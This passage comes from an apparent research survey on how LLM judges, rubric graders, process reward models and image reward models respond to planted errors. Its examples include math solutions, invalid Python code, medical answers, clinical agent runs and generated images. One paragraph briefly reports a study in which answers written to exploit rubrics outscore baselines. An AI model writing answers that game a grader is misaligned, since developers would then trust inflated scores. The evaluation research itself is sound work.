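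A script made every edit, and each wrong number was close to the original, such as one or two away. Each of three judges assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted. R1-distill, the smallest, is the judge the metric's creators used. The table shows how many solutions each judge approved.

| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
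| Number changed in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Putting a wrong number in the reasoning did not measurably change any judge's approval. The uncertainty in this comparison is only 1.5 points either way for V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. Deleting a quarter of the reasoning lowered approval by only 8, 6 and 3 points, even though the gap was visible.

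V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 reacted to a wrong final answer, but they approved more solutions when the wrong value also ran through the reasoning. The fourth version contains every error in the third and usually more, so these two models would put a graded series built from the two versions in the wrong order. This is probably because changing only the last line creates a contradiction, which a judge can spot without checking any mathematics. R1-distill ordered the two versions correctly but approved most solutions in both.

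One caveat to the result for the changed number is that Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used that number. The models that wrote the solutions could produce tens of thousands of tokens, and a wrong digit in a side calculation could look like a slip. A stricter version would carry the wrong number through the next few steps and then return to the right answer. The caveat doesn't apply to the comparison between the two versions with wrong answers.

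Requiring the judge's approval lowered the average Pass@64 by 19.7 points for an older generation of solvers, but by only 4.1 points for current ones. Given the insensitivity found in the audit, there is little reason to take the smaller drop as proof that current solvers reason soundly.

### Severity in medical reasoning

MedPRMBench is the only one of these studies that assigns severity levels to the errors it plants. Each of its 6,500 test questions has a correct chain of reasoning and a damaged one, and the planted errors are of 14 types. The severity score depends partly on the safety rating of the targeted step, which counts as 1.0 for Critical, 0.7 for Major, 0.4 for Moderate and 0.1 for Minor. This rating has a weight of 0.35, so moving an error from a Minor to a Critical step adds 0.315 to the score, as much as damaging nine more steps in a chain of ten.

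A separate rule sorts the damaged chains into four levels, based only on the safety rating and the damage to the steps. It put 3,318 test chains in Critical, 3,008 in Major, 157 in Moderate and 17 in Minor. Because 97% of the chains are in the top two levels, the benchmark provides little evidence of how detection changes from mild to severe cases. For example, a 75% detection rate measured on the 17 Minor chains would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

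The paper comes closest to testing by severity with a "Hard Subset" of 700 chains that have low severity scores. Eight of nine leading language models did worse on this subset than on the full set, but the average drop across all nine was only 1.5 points. These points are on PRMScore, which averages two accuracy measures (F1 scores), one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. A drop is what one would expect if milder errors are harder to spot. But the subset was also limited to chains where GPT-4o-mini had failed the question eight times out of eight and the planted error left the final answer unchanged. Either condition could make a chain harder to judge.

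Results by type of error say more about whether detection follows harm. The process reward model that the team trained on similar chains found these shares of the wrong steps:

| Planted error | Steps detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 97.5% |
| Redundant step | 94.6% |
| Invented patient information | 86.4% |
| Missing safety check | 68.8% |
| False medical fact | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | 53.4% |

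The model caught nearly all unnecessary steps, such as an extra scan for a clear case of appendicitis, but missed almost a third of the steps that omitted a safety check. Omissions may be harder to catch because there is no false sentence to flag. The model also had a low detection rate for false medical facts, probably because it lacks the knowledge needed to recognize them, as with factual errors in chat answers.

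Process reward models detect omissions better when their training data includes examples of them. Replacing chains without missing safety checks with an equal number of comparable chains that had them raised detection of that error by 20.2 points. It also raised the share of clean chains with at least one false alarm by 1.6 points. Skill in mathematics transfers poorly to medicine. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B found only 31.7% of the wrong medical steps.

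A high detection rate can also be misleading. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model prompted to check each step, found 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones in the same chains. When a model rejects so many correct steps, the lowest step score would be low for almost any chain, clean or damaged.

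## Do LLM judges and rubric graders lower their scores as damage grows?

An LLM judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" can't lower its score gradually for a single answer. But it can approve a smaller share of answers as damage grows, and the overall score that developers calculate from those approvals can fall too. Damage can go unnoticed because the judge may approve damaged answers, or because its rejections may not show up in the overall score. A rubric grader may also miss damage that doesn't affect any of the rubric's criteria.

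### Invalid code with a high score

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, ran into the first two problems while repeating an earlier evaluation. The evaluation uses 421 short Python problems from two public sets, HumanEval and MBPP, to test three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. One is the base model, and the other two were trained further with GRPO, one with rewards from running its code against tests and the other with rewards from an LLM judge. The judge in the evaluation is the larger Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. It receives the problem, a reference solution and the answer, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect without running the code.

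In the first run, each version generated 32 answers per problem. For the second, Fetanat downloaded the released copies of the trained models and generated 128 answers per problem on different hardware. The base model behaved as before, but most of the trained models' answers were no longer valid Python and could not run. Nearly all the failures were bracket errors, such as the extra closing parenthesis in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`.

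| Model | Invalid answers, first run | Invalid answers, second run | Judge's Pass@32, first run | Judge's Pass@32, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.39% | 0.40% | 95.96% | 96.10% |
| Trained on test results | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.72% | 92.70% |
| Trained on a judge's verdicts | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.67% | 93.95% |

A developer with only the judge's scores would see a drop of about three points for each trained model. For the model trained on a judge's verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.07 to 5.38 points, which barely excludes zero.

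### Why one approval is enough

Pass@k needs only one success among k answers to a problem, and the overall score is an average over all problems. If a model wrote n answers to a problem and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn at random include no success.

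Pass@k is a sensible measure when a test can identify a working program, since the user needs only one. It is a poor way to detect damage. Suppose the judge approves only 6 of 128 answers to a problem. Pass@1 is then 4.7%, but Pass@32 is 83% and Pass@128 is 100%. The other 122 answers could get much worse without changing any of these scores.

Fetanat added a syntax gate to separate this effect from the judge's own mistakes. The gate counts an approval only if Python's parser also accepts the code. The table shows the base model's lead, in points, over the model trained on a judge's verdicts. Every comparison uses the same second-run answers.

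| What counts as success | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves and the code is valid | 56.3 | 37.3 | 30.6 |
| Judge approves | 16.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Code passes the tests | 22.3 | 18.1 | 15.9 |

At one attempt, the judge's approval of invalid code shrinks the lead from 56 points to 16. The judge reacted to the brackets but still approved 60.6% of the answers that could not run, compared with 83.4% of the valid ones. With the gate in place, allowing 128 attempts shrinks the lead from 56 points to 31. Either effect alone leaves a lead that a developer would notice, but together they reduce it to 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.6.

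The tests also fail some correct programs, because MBPP's prompts don't give the function name that the tests call. When Fetanat supplied the names and had the base model write new answers, its Pass@128 on those problems rose from 12% to 79%. The tests are still useful for checking whether two models differ, but the gap between the judge's scores and the test results overstates how lenient the judge is.

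### Adding the brackets on purpose

The accidental damage was severe, so Fetanat also ran a controlled test with milder damage. The test takes the base model's answers, 32 per problem, and adds one extra bracket to a chosen share of them. Each larger share includes the answers damaged at the smaller shares.

| Share of answers damaged (target) | Judge's Pass@1 | Pass@1 with the gate | Judge's Pass@32 | Pass@32 with the gate |
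|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 33.6% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 100% | about 60% | 0% | 91.9% | 0% |

At target shares of 10% and 30%, the judge's Pass@32 was 96.2% and 96.0%, so it hardly moved until nearly every answer was broken.

At the 60% level, even the gate lowered Pass@32 by only 1.2 points. A scorer that never approved invalid code would also have missed most of this damage, because about 13 of the 32 answers to a typical problem were still intact. At the 100% level no intact answers remained, so the judge's score of 91.9% came entirely from approving code that can't run. The accidental damage was less evenly spread, and for the model trained on a judge's verdicts, 105 of the 421 problems had no valid answer. This helps explain why the gate exposed much more damage there.

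Severity here is the share of answers with an error, and every damaged answer has exactly one extra bracket. So the test can't show whether three extra brackets in an answer would lower the judge's approval rate more than one.

### How far the result reaches

Developers who use an LLM to judge code usually want it to stand in for running the code, and for that purpose approving an answer with a stray bracket is a mistake. A teacher marking the method might overlook the bracket, though, and the judge's instructions asked whether the answer was correct but didn't mention whether it would run. The instructions also told the judge to give its verdict without any reasoning.

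A smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, did better with the same instructions, approving only 30.4% of the invalid answers from the model trained on a judge's verdicts. Its Pass@32 for that model fell from 96.0% to 80.0% between the two runs.

Fetanat describes the study as closer to one incident than two, because both damaged models came from the same release pipeline. The cause is unknown. It could be corrupted files, a changed prompt template or a mismatch in how the software split text into tokens, and the surviving records don't show which. The study gives no evidence that training on a judge's rewards taught the model to write bad brackets, and the model trained on test results had almost the same problem. Both judges belong to one model family from 2024, so the approval rates may not apply to others, though the arithmetic of Pass@k applies to any judge. Fetanat recommends reporting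 every judge-based score with the share of answers that parse, which takes almost no effort.

### What a list of criteria leaves out

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses a rubric grader. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Damage changes this score only if it changes the verdict on at least one criterion. Suppose a rubric for a question about a mild headache gives 5 points for recommending paracetamol, 4 for warning against exceeding the daily limit and 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and deducts 6 for recommending antibiotics. An answer that earns all 12 points could change in these ways:

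| Change to the answer (invented) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Advice about seeing a doctor removed | 0.75 |
| Antibiotics recommended as well | 0.50 |
| Two paragraphs on the history of aspirin added | 1.00 |
| "500 mg" becomes "5,000 mg" | 1.00 |

Removing a required point costs marks automatically. An addition or a wrong number costs marks only if whoever wrote the rubric anticipated it.

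*Chasing the Tail* (2025) presents the same property as an advantage. A rubric-based reward ignores irrelevant aspects of an answer by design, so a policy should gain less from superficial features. In practice, these features can still affect rubric-based judgments. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested rubric-based preferences on RM-Bench, keeping the correct answer concise while making the wrong one longer or adding formatting to it. Accuracy generally fell, most sharply in chat and safety, partly because generated rubrics can include unnecessary criteria about style.

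*RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026) measured how graders' scores changed with increasing damage to responses on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general requests. The study reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random or added irrelevant ones, in increasing amounts. Reversal lowered scores steadily, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. With irrelevant additions, scores often fell by a quarter only after more than 35% of the sentences had been changed, and the study concludes that the graders often fail to penalise filler. Because one result is a slope and the other a threshold, these figures don't show how many times stronger the response to reversal was.

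*RubricAtlas* (2026) uses rubrics to grade long reports written by AI research agents. Deleting every passage that answered one of a report's questions lowered the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores for questions whose answers lost no passages changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges graded the same report twice, so the drop reflects the missing content and not just a shorter report. Making reports 40% longer with text from an unrelated topic had no detectable effect. The estimates were +1.1 and +0.8 points out of 100, and with 30 reports the experiment could rule out only effects larger than about 3 points.

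A developer can look for such gaps before using a rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) asks a language model to write the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. The rubric doesn't penalise whatever is wrong with that answer.

### Medical errors under medical rubrics

The same gap that lets irrelevant text through can also let through dangerous errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers and graded the original and altered versions with the rubrics of three benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 (2025) wrote the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inserted the errors without seeing the rubrics. A script limited the size of each edit, so a dosage error could replace only a few words, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment. Twelve clinical reviewers then assessed 117 sampled pairs from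 HealthBench, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80% of reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

| Benchmark | Grader | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | GPT-4.1 (2025) | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

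The last column is the study's nearest equivalent to a false-alarm rate. A grader that changed its verdicts at random would favour each version equally often, so some of the original's wins are probably also luck. The original leads by 20 percentage points on HealthBench and by about 3 on HealthBench Professional. Rubrics average eleven criteria in HealthBench but only two in HealthBench Professional, so an error there has far fewer chances to affect the score. The two benchmarks also use different graders, so the number of criteria may not explain the whole gap.

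On HealthBench, the response depended heavily on the type of error:

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Omitted step or safeguard | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
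| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

This order doesn't match how harmful the errors are. The clinical reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's care, yet the rubrics were among the worst at penalizing them. Someone writing a rubric can foresee that an answer should send a person with chest pain to hospital, but not every number that an answer might get wrong. Even omissions lowered the score in only a third of pairs, because removing a step has no effect on the score unless a criterion covers that step.

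In the same study, Farrow and colleagues also graded 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, using rubrics written by another language model that had access to the background material for each question. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

### Faults in the criteria and in the grader

A criterion can also cover the right subject and still measure damage poorly. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used LLM judges to look for faults in clinical rubrics, and its main judge flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as bundling several requirements. That figure is rough, because the share flagged varied a good deal with the judge. If a bundled criterion requires a drug, a dose and a follow-up visit, a strict grader withholds all the points when the dose is wrong, so a further error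 in the follow-up doesn't lower the score. A lenient grader may award all the points despite the first error.

Sometimes the grader's verdict depends little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion for 1,000 HealthBench conversations but left the conversations and answers unchanged, so a judge following the criterion should have reversed its verdict. The judge did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a Llama model. A judge that gives the same verdict for opposite criteria is probably rating its general impression of the answer, which a small planted error may hardly change.

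Two remedies in *When Rubrics Fail* caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The first adds a criterion for each known type of error. On part of HealthBench, it detected 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments, but it often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. The second splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. Farrow and colleagues tried it on 380 pairs of original and altered answers that the rubric had scored the same. It flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may be correct.

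### Judges of clinical agents

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured false alarms more directly. It studied AI agents that look up test results and place orders in a simulated patient record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct runs, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models judged every run, correct or faulty, on its own.

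The judges' accuracy depended most on how much of the run they could see. Given only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they also saw the agent's requests to the record system, they flagged about 40% of correct runs, and when they saw the system's responses too, they flagged 6–8%. The table shows each judge's results when it had the full record of the run and was told to check it step by step. All six judges date from 2025.

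| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% |

Ghafouri ranks the judges by how much more often they flag a faulty run than the clean run it came from. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B tie for first on this measure, although gpt-oss 120B detects the most faults. Even a few false alarms matter when faults are rare. If 1% of runs contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of runs did.

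A rule-based checker with access to the full patient records detected 71% of the faults, and a majority of the six judges detected 87%. Accepting a flag from either one raised detection to 97%, because they miss different kinds of faults. The checker found every skipped laboratory check but no wrong clinical codes, while the majority of judges found every wrong code but only 35% of the cases in which the agent misreported a value from the records.

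Ghafouri gives no false-alarm rate for the combination, but the table allows a rough upper limit. Ghafouri counted a run as clean only if it passed the checker, so any false alarms on these runs came from the judges. If a majority means at least four of the six judges, the rates in the table imply that the combination flagged at most about 10% of the clean runs. The checker raised no false alarms because of how Ghafouri selected the runs, and it could well raise some on new runs.

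Each fault also has one of four levels of potential harm, set by rules that no clinician reviewed. After subtracting false alarms, the judges' detection rate was 16 percentage points higher for the most harmful faults than for the rest. But only 12 faults were at the top level, and nine of them were wrong doses, which most judges easily detected at any harm level. MedGemma, the one judge with medical training, was the exception and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

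Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had called a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. Clearer instructions about which discrepancies make a run unsafe might help in such cases, although changing the instructions made little difference overall.

### Stronger and newer judges

In both model families that Ghafouri tested at two sizes, the larger judge did better, but in Fetanat's study the larger judge approved twice as much invalid code as the smaller one. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks are very different and Fetanat's judges had to answer without reasoning. But they show that a tester can't assume a more capable model will be more sensitive to a given kind of damage. The newer judges of mathematical reasoning that approved solutions with a changed number are further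 evidence of this.

A stronger rubric grader still can't deduct points that the rubric doesn't provide for. Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with two 2026 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and a tie was still the most common result with each. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) compared Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as judges, using the same rubrics and answers. In just 4 of 60 cases, the choice of judge changed whether an answer written to exploit the rubric scored at least as high as the baseline answer.

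The same study found more variation when it changed the model that wrote the rubric. On 45 hard cases, exploits succeeded against 36% of the rubrics from Claude Opus 5, 42% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% of those from Claude Sonnet 5, all released in 2026. Adding a sentence that told the rubric writer to penalise overclaiming lowered these rates to 22%, 36% and 49%, though the drops for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance.

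Farrow and colleagues tested their 2026 graders on answers with only one planted error each. WorkflowPerturb provides the clearest test described so far of a judge at several severity levels. The scores from its judge, GPT-4o, levelled off after about a third of the steps were removed. It is still unknown whether current models would keep lowering their scores as errors accumulate.

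## Do image reward models rank images by how wrong they are?

A generated image can look bad, because of blur, noise or a hand with six fingers, or it can fail to match its prompt. An image reward model usually gives one score that covers both, so a low score doesn't show which fault caused it. Suppose the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt. One image is sharp but shows a blue shirt, and another shows the right scene out of focus. People can reasonably disagree about which is worse. A graded series of images therefore has to get worse in one of these ways while staying the same in the other.

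*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tests matching and looks separately, using pairs of a better and a worse image. In the matching pairs, which come from public preference data, the worse image gets an object, attribute, action, number or position wrong. In the looks pairs, the worse image is damaged. It has defocus blur in 350 pairs, motion blur in another 350, and a face, limb or object distorted by an image-editing model in 421.

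The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with ties counted as wrong and then with ties left out. CLIP measures how similar a text and an image are. Aesthetics rates how attractive an image is. PickScore, HPS v2.1 and ImageReward are reward models trained on people's choices between images. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are multimodal judges, which saw both images at once.

| Scorer | Matching the prompt | Looks |
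|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 38.1 / 59.5 | 34.4 / 68.4 |
| Aesthetics | 32.4 / 52.7 | 69.6 / 92.5 |
| PickScore | 58.8 / 64.6 | 83.8 / 89.6 |
| HPS v2.1 | 47.3 / 70.1 | 67.3 / 93.5 |
| ImageReward | 50.9 / 64.7 | 63.5 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 62.5 | 97.6 / 98.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.1 / 55.9 | 11.9 / 70.4 |

With ties left out, every scorer here did better on looks than on matching. Part of the reason may be that the damage to looks was added deliberately, while the matching errors came from ordinary generated images. However, Claude 3 Opus seems to have given most looks pairs equal scores, which would provide no training signal. The exact share of ties is uncertain, because Claude's accuracy on matching falls when ties are left out, and that can't happen if both accuracy figures are based on the same pairs with the same weights.

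### Blur and noise by degrees

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights are proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the pixel, so a larger σ gives a stronger blur. Motion blur averages the image along a line, as if the camera or the subject had moved. Varying the strength of either blur could produce a long graded series, but MJ-Bench compares a clean image with a single damaged one. Its average scores for visual quality also combine blur with distortion, so they don't show which of the two a weak reward model failed to detect.

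An earlier study did vary the strength. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Text-to-Image Evaluation with Patch-Level Perceptual and Semantic Credit Assignment*, proposed a metric called LEICA, which asks how probable an image is given its prompt. It isn't a reward model trained on preferences, but it also gives one score for looks and matching together. An encoder first turns the image into a grid of m codes from a fixed vocabulary, much as a text consists of words. OFA, a model that can generate images from text, then calculates the probability of each code, given the prompt and the codes before it. The score is

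LEICA = (1/m) Σ S_t H_t

where H_t rises with the logarithm of code t's probability but is zero for extremely improbable codes, and S_t is larger for patches that CLIP matches to the prompt. Without H_t, a few rare codes could drag down the score of a good image. Without S_t, the background could dominate.

The team added increasing amounts of noise or blur to real photographs with captions, and the average score fell as the damage grew. The average score also fell as they replaced more keywords in the captions of unaltered photographs with random words. With more keywords replaced, the share of cases in which the true caption scored higher than the altered one rose from 70% to over 90%.

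The results for individual images are less smooth. The study reports Kendall's tau, but calculates it from pairs of a clean image and its damaged copy, so it measures detection and not the order of the damaged copies. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in which the clean image scored higher. At one fixed strength for each type of damage, this gives:

| Damage | LEICA | Average log-likelihood alone |
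|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 67% |
| Gaussian blur | 83% | 40% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 87% | 70% |
| Reconstruction by DALL-E's image encoder | 72% | 48% |

The blur was heavy, with a standard deviation of 8 pixels on an image 256 pixels wide, yet about one blurred copy in six outscored the original. With the plain log-likelihood, most blurred copies outscored the original. A likely reason is that blur removes detail, and an image with less detail is easier to predict. Whether damage raises or lowers the score can therefore depend on the type of damage, and a tester who tried only noise would have missed the fault.

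A metric's steady response to added noise is also weak evidence that it grades ordinary outputs well. In a small test, two people rated five images per prompt, all from the same generator. LEICA's scores had a correlation with their ratings of only 0.11 for Stable Diffusion and 0.26 for DALL-E. The correlations between the two raters were also low, at 0.20 and 0.30.

### Semantic error graphs

Unlike blur, errors of content have no natural scale. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) solved this by counting errors and comparing only images whose order is beyond dispute. Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, has 165 semantic error graphs, one per prompt. Each node in a graph is a group of images with the same errors, and an arrow leads from one node to another if the second has all the errors of the first and at least one more.

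For the boy with the fruit, the graph starts with correct images. One arrow leads to images without fruit and another to images with a blue shirt. Both then lead to images with both errors. No arrow connects the missing fruit with the blue shirt, so a metric can rank those two either way without penalty. The graph nests errors as the Apollo 11 series does, but adds branches. Metrics do score images with the same number of errors differently. For the prompt "The beach is crowded with red and white umbrellas", every metric penalised umbrellas standing in water more than a beach without umbrellas, though each has one error.

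A path that follows the arrows is called a walk. Three measures describe how a metric scores the images along the walks:

ordering = average over walks of Spearman's ρ between error count and score, with the sign reversed

separation = average over neighbouring nodes of max |F_i(x) − F_{i+1}(x)|

delta = average over neighbouring nodes of (s̄_i − s̄_{i+1}) / σ

Spearman's ρ is the correlation between two sets of ranks. F_i(x) is the share of images in node i that score x or less, so separation is 1 if two nodes' scores don't overlap. In delta, s̄_i is the mean score of node i, and σ is the standard deviation of the metric's scores over the whole benchmark.

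Here are invented scores for the example, with two images in each node:

| Node | Errors | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| No fruit | 1 | 0.60, 0.50 |
| Blue shirt | 1 | 0.95, 0.70 |
| No fruit and blue shirt | 2 | 0.40, 0.30 |

The walk through "no fruit" has six images in the right order, and its ρ is 0.96. In the walk through "blue shirt", one faulty image scores higher than both correct ones, which lowers ρ to 0.72. The ordering score is the average of the two ρ values, 0.84. Three of the four arrows connect nodes whose scores don't overlap, so each of those arrows has a separation of 1. The fourth, between the correct images and the blue shirts, has a separation of 0.5, so the average separation is 0.875. If σ is 0.25, delta is 1.0.

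The perfect walk doesn't reach 1 because its error counts contain ties and its scores don't. Saxon and colleagues point out that this puts metrics with continuous scores at a disadvantage. But separation may favour the same metrics. If two nodes have three images each and a metric gives them random scores without ties, the average separation is 0.57. If the random scores take only two equally likely values, the average separation is 0.31. Separation also has no direction, so a metric that scored every faulty image above every correct one would get the maximum separation.

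Delta has the same weakness as WorkflowPerturb's sensitivity formula, because the scores of the middle nodes in a walk cancel out. A metric that responded only to the first error could have the same delta as one that responded to every error.

### Cheap and expensive metrics

Saxon and colleagues compared metrics that require very different amounts of computation. CLIPScore and ALIGNScore measure the similarity between the prompt and the image. In TIFA and DSG, a language model turns the prompt into questions, such as "Is there a boy?", and a vision-language model answers them from the image. DSG also records which questions depend on others, so an image without a boy gets no credit for the boy's shirt. LLMScore compares the prompt with descriptions of the image, and VIEScore uses a vision-language model to score the image directly.

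The team also built the graphs in three ways. For the constructed graphs, they wrote a new prompt for each faulty version and generated images from it. For example, if the original prompt asked for a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear, the new prompt "A Christmas tree with lights" gives an image without the teddy bear. For the photograph graphs, they arranged stock photographs by their differences and wrote a prompt for one of them. For the natural-error graphs, they generated many images from one prompt and labelled the errors. The scores below are percentages, and the model in brackets answers the questions.

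| Metric | Ordering, constructed | Ordering, photographs | Ordering, natural errors | Separation, all graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| ALIGNScore | 77.6 | 70.2 | 62.6 | 92.8 |
| TIFA (GPT-4V) | 83.6 | 61.6 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| DSG (InstructBLIP) | 85.1 | 70.7 | 62.0 | 84.2 |
| DSG (GPT-4V) | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 84.2 |
| LLMScore (better version) | 61.6 | 44.4 | 54.1 | 73.5 |
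| VIEScore | 42.5 | 22.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 |

DSG with InstructBLIP led CLIPScore by 10 points on the constructed graphs but trailed it by 7 on natural errors. A developer who tested only constructed errors would have chosen the metric that was worse at ordering a generator's own mistakes. The sets of graphs also differ in their prompts and kinds of error, so the way the errors arose may not explain the whole reversal.

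Saxon and colleagues conclude that low-compute metrics such as CLIPScore are sufficient or even preferable for detecting errors of this kind. This is reasonable on computation, since DSG with GPT-4V needs roughly a million times as much per image. It is less convincing on quality, because DSG with GPT-4V orders natural errors best, and the low-compute metrics' lead in separation may partly reflect their continuous scores. Saxon and colleagues also report diminishing returns from better vision-language models, with a gain of under 1% on natural errors when GPT-4V replaces a model called mPLUG, but their table shows gains of 1.3 points for TIFA and 14.6 for DSG. VIEScore's poor result suggests that asking a model about one requirement at a time works better than asking it for a score, at least with the models of 2024.

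### Reward models on edited drawings

T2IScoreScore didn't include any reward models trained on human preferences. *SVGFaith* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on vector graphics, which are images drawn from code. Deleting or recolouring one element in the code leaves every other element unchanged, which is hard to achieve with photographs. The drawback is that icons and simple illustrations look unlike the photographs and paintings that people usually request.

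SVGFaith has 1,842 controlled pairs, divided among eight kinds of requirement. Half of the pairs consist of two pictures for one prompt, one of which breaks a single requirement. The other half consist of two descriptions for one picture. Some of the faulty pictures were made with rules that delete parts, remove one of several objects or recolour an element. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the code for others, such as those with a wrong position or a forbidden object, because these need several coordinated changes. Three annotators had to agree on nearly every pair.

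The table shows the percentage of times each scorer gave the correct picture the higher score. The judge is Qwen3.5-122B, which rates each picture from 1 to 5. SVGFaith-Score is the team's own metric.

| Requirement | CLIP | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | ImageReward | Judge | SVGFaith-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content is absent | 84.6 | 79.7 | 44.7 | 43.9 | 98.4 | 92.7 |
| Attributes on the right objects | 62.8 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 85.1 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
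| Relative size | 50.8 | 56.5 | 73.4 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 90.3 |
| Relative position | 45.5 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 78.9 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Right object | 78.9 | 88.6 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Right number | 61.2 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 98.1 |
| All parts present | 69.3 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| One detail in a long prompt | 74.8 | 95.1 | 99.0 | 87.4 | 85.4 | 96.1 |

HPS v2.1 is almost perfect when a part is missing but worse than chance when a forbidden object is present. One possible explanation is that it scores fuller pictures higher. That would help when a part is missing, because the faulty picture is emptier, and hurt when a forbidden object is present, because the faulty picture is usually fuller. ImageReward's results show the same contrast.

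The pairs with two descriptions offer a partial check, because the picture stays the same and its fullness can't favour either description. On these pairs, HPS v2.1's accuracy drops from 99.0% to 34.8% on missing parts and rises from 44.7% to 99.2% on forbidden content. ImageReward's accuracy drops from 92.1% to 57.1% on missing parts and rises from 43.9% to 96.7% on forbidden content. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the two descriptions are different prompts and their scores may have different offsets. A more direct test would be to take a correct picture, add an object that the prompt neither requests nor forbids, and see whether the score rises.

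SVGFaith-Score works much like DSG but uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If q_i is the probability that the picture meets requirement i, the metric calculates

g_i = q_i × Π (1 + q_j)/2

where the product covers every requirement j that i presupposes, and then averages g_i over all requirements. Suppose the prompt asks for a red apple. If "there is an apple" gets 0.2 and "the apple is red" gets 0.9, the colour counts for only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the picture scores 0.37. Because each unmet requirement lowers the average, this design should in principle respond to a second and third error. Liang and colleagues didn't test that. Their controlled pairs each have one broken requirement and no severity levels.

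### From edited drawings to real outputs

The second part of SVGFaith has 1,327 pairs of real outputs from six generators. Three annotators were told to ignore visual polish and choose the picture that matched the prompt better. The results are again in per cent.

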